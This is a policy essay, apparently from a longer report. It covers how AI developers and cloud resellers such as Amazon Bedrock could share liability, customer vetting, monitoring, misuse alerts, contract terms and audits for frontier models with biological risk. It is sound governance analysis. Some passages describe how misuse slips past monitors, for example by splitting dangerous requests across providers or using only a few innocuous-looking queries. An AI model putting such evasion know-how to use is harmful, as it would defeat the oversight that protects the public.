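The AI Act and SB 53 already come close to making the developer solely responsible. One reason to do so is that the developer trained the model, decided it was safe to release and chose who could sell it. Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud, can't retrain the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Making one company responsible also spares regulators from having to settle disputes between the developer and the cloud over who is to blame.

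Cobbe and colleagues also base an argument on the control that software companies have over their products. A company that sold software on a disk in the 1990s had little control over it after the sale, while a company that sells software as a service can change the terms or withdraw the product at any time. Cobbe and colleagues observe that such companies use their contracts to keep this control while disclaiming responsibility for what customers do with the service. Holding the developer responsible would at least stop it from earning revenue from the service while denying responsibility for the resulting harm.

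A stronger version is strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. A review of the paper on the legal site Jotwell mentions arguments for using strict liability when many companies build a system together. Suppose, with invented figures, that better monitoring on Bedrock would cost Amazon €2 million a year and prevent €5 million a year in expected harm. If Anthropic were liable for that harm, it could cover Amazon's costs and still save €3 million a year. Amazon would then have a reason to do the monitoring even though the law placed no duty on it.

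That bargain works only if Anthropic can check what it gets in return. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see who else is involved. A company usually knows the businesses it deals with directly, and perhaps the next ones along, but on Bedrock Anthropic may not even know who the first customer is. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that a company held responsible for something it can't control may only pretend to comply. They had in mind small businesses that answer for how someone else trained a model, but a developer that vouches for safeguards on machines it can't access has much the same problem.

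The reply is that the developer chose to sell through the cloud. OpenAI keeps Rosalind off Bedrock, and Anthropic could do the same with Fable or insist on better information from Amazon. This is convincing for the most dangerous models. For others, both options could have drawbacks. Hospitals tied to Bedrock would lose a model that was withdrawn from it, and customers have already objected to letting Anthropic read their prompts. The reply also depends on the developer being able to bargain. Anthropic probably can, but a smaller developer may have to accept a cloud's standard terms and still answer for the results.

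### If the cloud provider answers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compare cloud companies with banks and airlines. Governments already require airlines to check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding to some people, because an airline is in a better position to do this than an official would be. The paper gives cloud companies four similar jobs:

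- As securers, they protect models from theft.
- As record keepers, they store information about who used their computers and how much.
- As verifiers, they check customers' identities and whether customers are doing what they claim.
- As enforcers, they slow down or cut off customers who break the rules.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes detailed identity checks. Cloud companies would verify any customer whose total use of computing power passed a threshold, look for fraud, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Unlike a ban on chip exports, this lets the government decide later whether to restrict access, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while exported chips can't be recalled.

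Both papers are mainly about finding people who train frontier models. Egan and Heim leave the large-scale running of models for later work. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models, although they say the same four jobs could help governments that wanted to regulate them. Bedrock is such a service when it sells Claude, and some of their reasoning applies differently to it.

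Heim and colleagues considered it highly feasible for a cloud company to close a customer's account, but thought the company couldn't police a particular model's behaviour without looking at the customer's code or data. Enforcement is easier on Bedrock because Amazon itself installed the model and every prompt passes through Amazon's machines.

A computing threshold will identify customers who train frontier models. Choosing whom to check for misuse of existing models is harder, because someone planning a poisoning might spend only a few dollars on questions. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers looking for unusually heavy use in tasks where heavier use gives better results, such as searching code for vulnerabilities. It is uncertain whether such misuse would stand out from ordinary heavy use, and this method would miss the poisoner, who needs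 only a few questions.

Heim and colleagues could defend their scheme on privacy grounds by pointing out that very few companies train frontier models, and that European privacy law mostly protects people, not companies. That defense is much weaker for Bedrock, where prompts may contain patients' records or employees' complaints. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unsettled how much of it privacy laws allow.

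*Comprehensive AI governance* suggests that cloud providers could reduce the intrusion by keeping logs only when a precise filter detects a particular kind of misuse. Amazon already does something similar with OpenAI's models, but this approach misses projects made up of harmless-looking questions. Heim and colleagues propose spot checks for most activity and continuous monitoring for the riskiest. On Bedrock, that could mean storing all traffic from approved biology users, who have agreed to it, and much less from everyone else.

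Amazon also knows less than Anthropic about what Claude can do and, if the customer has a biology grant, about the approved project. Anthropic should therefore have to help with the monitoring, but Amazon should still take part. It can notice unusual activity and ask Anthropic about it, just as a bank can notice strange payments without understanding the customer's trade and ask someone who does.

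### NTI's tiers and the duties of a host

In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a more detailed proposal for biology, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). The framework covers specialised tools trained on biological data, such as models that design proteins. It sorts tools into four risk levels and sets different conditions for people who download a whole model and people who use it through an interface.

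| Risk level | Example | Who may download the model | Who may use it through an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Learns from a broad range of protein or genome sequences, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
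| 4, high | Learns from genomes of dangerous pathogens and new laboratory data on what their variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

The checks get stricter at each step. To establish that someone is legitimate, a host might check an institutional email address. To confirm a reason for access, it would look at identity documents or arrange a video call, and check that the person belongs to the scientific community. For a specific project, it would ask for funding documents and contact someone else at the institution. Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from companies that make DNA to order, which already screen customers who want sequences resembling those of pathogens.

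From level 2 upwards, someone who uses a tool through an interface faces the checks for one level lower, because the host can monitor its use and keep its guardrails in place. Someone who downloads a model can remove the guardrails and pass on copies. Carter and Butchello suggest that hosts watch for unusual numbers or patterns of queries, recheck heavy users and log any warnings. The host could then question the user or refuse to answer.

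One proposal defines a platform as both the computers that hold a tool and the organisation that "takes responsibility" for its governance and access. If that applied to Claude, Amazon would have to do much more than rent out machines. The lighter checks for interface users would also depend on Amazon's monitoring. If neither Amazon nor Anthropic reviewed a customer's requests, the customer still could not copy the model or remove its filters, but much of the reason for easier access would be gone.

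The framework would need adapting before it could serve as a rule for frontier models. Claude can help with many kinds of biology and with other work, so a single risk level may not describe it well. Anthropic's high-risk biology grants also go further than NTI's highest level for interface users, since each covers a specific project. Carter and Butchello developed the framework from case studies, interviews and a workshop, and present its checks as guidance that needs more work.

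They also report problems that would affect any host. Tests of legitimacy tend to favour scientists at rich, established institutions, so some interviewees wanted flexible criteria and a human making the decision. One feared that scientists would avoid identifying themselves because their research interests could make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation. Checks also cost money, and a small academic developer may not have the staff to run them for years, which is an argument for letting a large host run them.

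### A written division of tasks

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues for dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. In the poisoning, Anthropic contributed the model and knew most about its dangers, while Amazon controlled the account and had the best chance of noticing the project. Neither company did everything that made the poisoning possible, so it would be odd to hold one responsible for all of it.

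The table sketches how the companies could divide the work on Bedrock. It is an illustration, and neither company has published such an agreement.

| Task | Anthropic | Amazon | Information they exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Tests it and sets the filter's rules | Reports weaknesses its staff find | Test results and known bypasses |
| Real-time classifier | Supplies and updates it | Installs each update by a deadline | Version in use and share of requests blocked |
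| Customer vetting | Approves the laboratory and project | Matches the approval to an account | Approval, expiry and any withdrawal |
| Offline monitoring | Describes the patterns to look for | Stores and reviews the records | Warnings, with text only in serious cases |
| Enforcement | Can ask for a suspension | Suspends the account and hears appeals | Reasons and outcome |
| Incident reports | Reports to regulators | Tells Anthropic within a day | Evidence needed for the report |

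In the 60-victim version of the poisoning, Amazon would have to tell Anthropic by 4 March, and Anthropic's ordinary Californian deadline would move from 4 April to 19 March. Anthropic would receive some of the employee's conversations, but only after people had been hurt, which is much less intrusive than receiving every customer's text in advance.

European data protection law offers a partial precedent. Cobbe and colleagues describe rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice found that several companies could be responsible for the same chain of data processing. A company that influences the processing can be responsible even without access to the data, though usually not for stages it doesn't influence. What companies actually do counts for more than the roles they give themselves in a contract. The rulings concern personal data, but if the same reasoning applied to AI safeguards, Anthropic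 couldn't escape responsibility for its models on Bedrock just by arranging not to see the prompts, and Amazon couldn't escape it by calling itself a mere reseller.

A written division of responsibility can leave gaps. If the companies wrote their agreement for Fable alone, it might not cover the answers Opus 4.8 gives after Fable blocks a question. Each company could then truthfully say it had done its part. An intermediary platform adds another contract, which could have gaps too. The law could make the developer responsible for any task the agreement doesn't assign. Anthropic would then have a strong reason to look for gaps before signing.

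A model on another company's platform may also have too many safeguards because, as Ansari points out, it comes under both companies' rules. Google, for example, scans images sent to Claude on its cloud for suspected child abuse material, separately from Anthropic's own filters. This gives the public a second layer of protection that the developer can't turn off, but it may also subject honest customers to blocks they can't adjust or appeal. Two biology filters set by different companies could block many more legitimate questions than either does alone, so the agreement should also state who fixes mistakes.

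Voluntary promises need the same kind of division. In 2023, seven leading American AI companies agreed to voluntary safety standards, and Egan and Heim noted that the cybersecurity promises would work only if the companies supplying the computers carried them out too. On Bedrock, Anthropic's promises about misuse likewise depend on Amazon, which does the reviewing there. A cloud company's promises about models it develops may not cover models it resells. Each company could remove much of the doubt by listing in its safety framework which channels each promise covers.

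### Portable verification

Whoever is legally responsible, the simplest practical measure that would help is to let customers use an approval from one channel on another. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme already links approvals to cloud accounts, so the basic method works.

A portable approval for a vaccine laboratory could state who checked the laboratory, which project the approval covers and when it expires. It should also be short-lived. If it lapsed every 24 hours unless Anthropic renewed it, a withdrawn approval would stop working on Bedrock within a day, even if nobody told Amazon.

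An Amazon reviewer needs the approval to include a project description, but a laboratory may not want several companies to know about an unpublished vaccine. Leaving the description out would protect the secret but make the review much less useful. The reviewer's need seems to outweigh secrecy for high-risk projects, while a broad description such as "vaccine research" might be enough for a standard grant.

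Companies would save money if they accepted each other's approvals of laboratories. If five companies each checked the same 200 laboratories, they would carry out 1,000 checks, when 200 might do. Shared approvals would also help competition, since a laboratory could change suppliers without being checked again. Sharing refusals would hurt competition, because one company's mistake could shut a laboratory out everywhere. The companies should therefore share approvals but decide separately about laboratories that have not been approved.

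Like an identity check, a portable approval wouldn't have stopped the poisoner, and it wouldn't stop a thief with an approved laboratory's password.

### Shared misuse alerts

Alerts would help with misuse spread across several companies. Heim and colleagues recommend that cloud companies use standard reports so that a developer can't hide a large training run by splitting it among them. The same reasoning applies to a person who splits dangerous requests between Anthropic and Bedrock.

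Companies can share confirmed cases fairly easily. Anthropic warned other AI companies about the virologists' platform, and a standing arrangement could speed up such warnings. But neither set of six requests would be enough to confirm anything. To catch the person who sent them, the companies would have to exchange weak suspicions, many of them about innocent people.

In a hypothetical case, 20,000 honest customers use both Amazon's and Anthropic's services, as do ten people who split dangerous projects between the two. Each company's monitor flags as weakly suspicious 1% of the honest customers and 80% of the dangerous ones. If Amazon sent Anthropic all its flags, it would name about 200 honest customers and eight dangerous ones. If the companies acted only on customers flagged by both monitors, they would expect to act on about two honest customers and six dangerous ones. A neutral body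 could compare coded identities and reveal only the matches.

Those figures are invented, and they make the idea look better than it is by assuming that the two monitors make independent mistakes. Honest virologists would look suspicious on both services for the same reason. If 200 of them used both services and each monitor flagged half at random, there would be another 50 innocent matches. Matching also fails if the dangerous customer registers under two names. A person should therefore review each match, and a match should never trigger an automatic ban.

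Competition law is another difficulty, because these companies sell rival services and would be sharing information about customers. Egan and Heim recommended that the US government publish guidance on what cloud companies may share under antitrust law. A narrow alert about suspected weapons work should be easier to defend than a general exchange of customer records.

Developers may also have mixed feelings about receiving alerts. Under California law, a message from Amazon could start Anthropic's reporting period earlier than if Anthropic had remained unaware of the problem. This is a reason to make the most serious alerts compulsory.

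### Minimum safeguards in resale contracts

Developers and clouds could put most of the division of tasks into their resale contracts without waiting for a new law. For a model as capable as Fable, the contract should at least require:

- a current classifier, with a deadline for installing updates
- a named reviewer and a deadline for reading serious warnings
- prompt notice to the developer when someone is hurt
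- a way to suspend one customer or the whole model within hours

These contract terms should specify results, because filtering means different things on different platforms. Ansari compares Amazon's paid filter, which customers configure themselves, with a free OpenAI tool that a customer's software has to call separately. A contract that required only "output filtering" could permit either. A better contract would require the service to block, for instance, at least 95% of an agreed set of dangerous questions and no more than 2% of an agreed set of harmless ones. The second limit would prevent Amazon from meeting the contract by blocking nearly all biology questions.

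The three big clouds can probably afford round-the-clock review, because they already employ security staff and handle urgent requests. A smaller cloud company might find it too expensive, and even fewer companies would then sell frontier models. Cobbe and colleagues were already worried in 2023 about how much of the AI industry depended on Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A smaller company could buy review from a specialist, or sell only models that don't need it.

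A more basic weakness of contracts is that outsiders rarely see them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds relatively little empirical documentation of the relationships between companies in these supply chains. A regulator or customer can't tell whether Amazon has promised to notify Anthropic within an hour, within a month, or at all. The companies could publish the safety terms and keep the prices secret.

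### An independent audit of each channel

An auditor could check whether the companies keep these promises. It might send the same 200 test questions through Anthropic's own service and each cloud. If Anthropic's service blocked 190 and Bedrock blocked 150, someone would have to explain the difference. The auditor could also spread a fake dangerous project over a month of harmless-looking questions and see whether any reviewer noticed. This would test offline monitoring without exposing a real customer's text. The operator must not know which accounts belong to the auditor, or it could give them special attention.

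Test questions can't reveal everything, so the auditor would also need to inspect the operator's systems to check which classifier was running, who had read the alerts and how long the last suspension took. Ansari found that no major provider yet offers customers cryptographic proof of what is running behind a frontier model's interface, though he expects the technology to need only about two or three more years of work. Until such proof is available, an auditor has to rely partly on what the operator shows it.

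Audits would also clear up simpler confusion, such as how long Google keeps logs. Ansari reports that Google's safety addendum requires 60 days of logging for the models it covers, but the version last modified on 30 July 2026 sets a maximum of 30 days. Google may have changed the period, or one of the figures may be wrong. Customers who have to tell patients or partners how long their data will be kept need to know which figure applies.

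The main problem is that audits go out of date quickly. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. Auditing each version on Anthropic's own platform and the three big clouds would have taken twelve audits in about five months. It would be less work to run the test questions on every channel at each release, and to reserve full inspections for once a year and for channels where the developer can't see the records. On that basis, full inspections should start with Bedrock.
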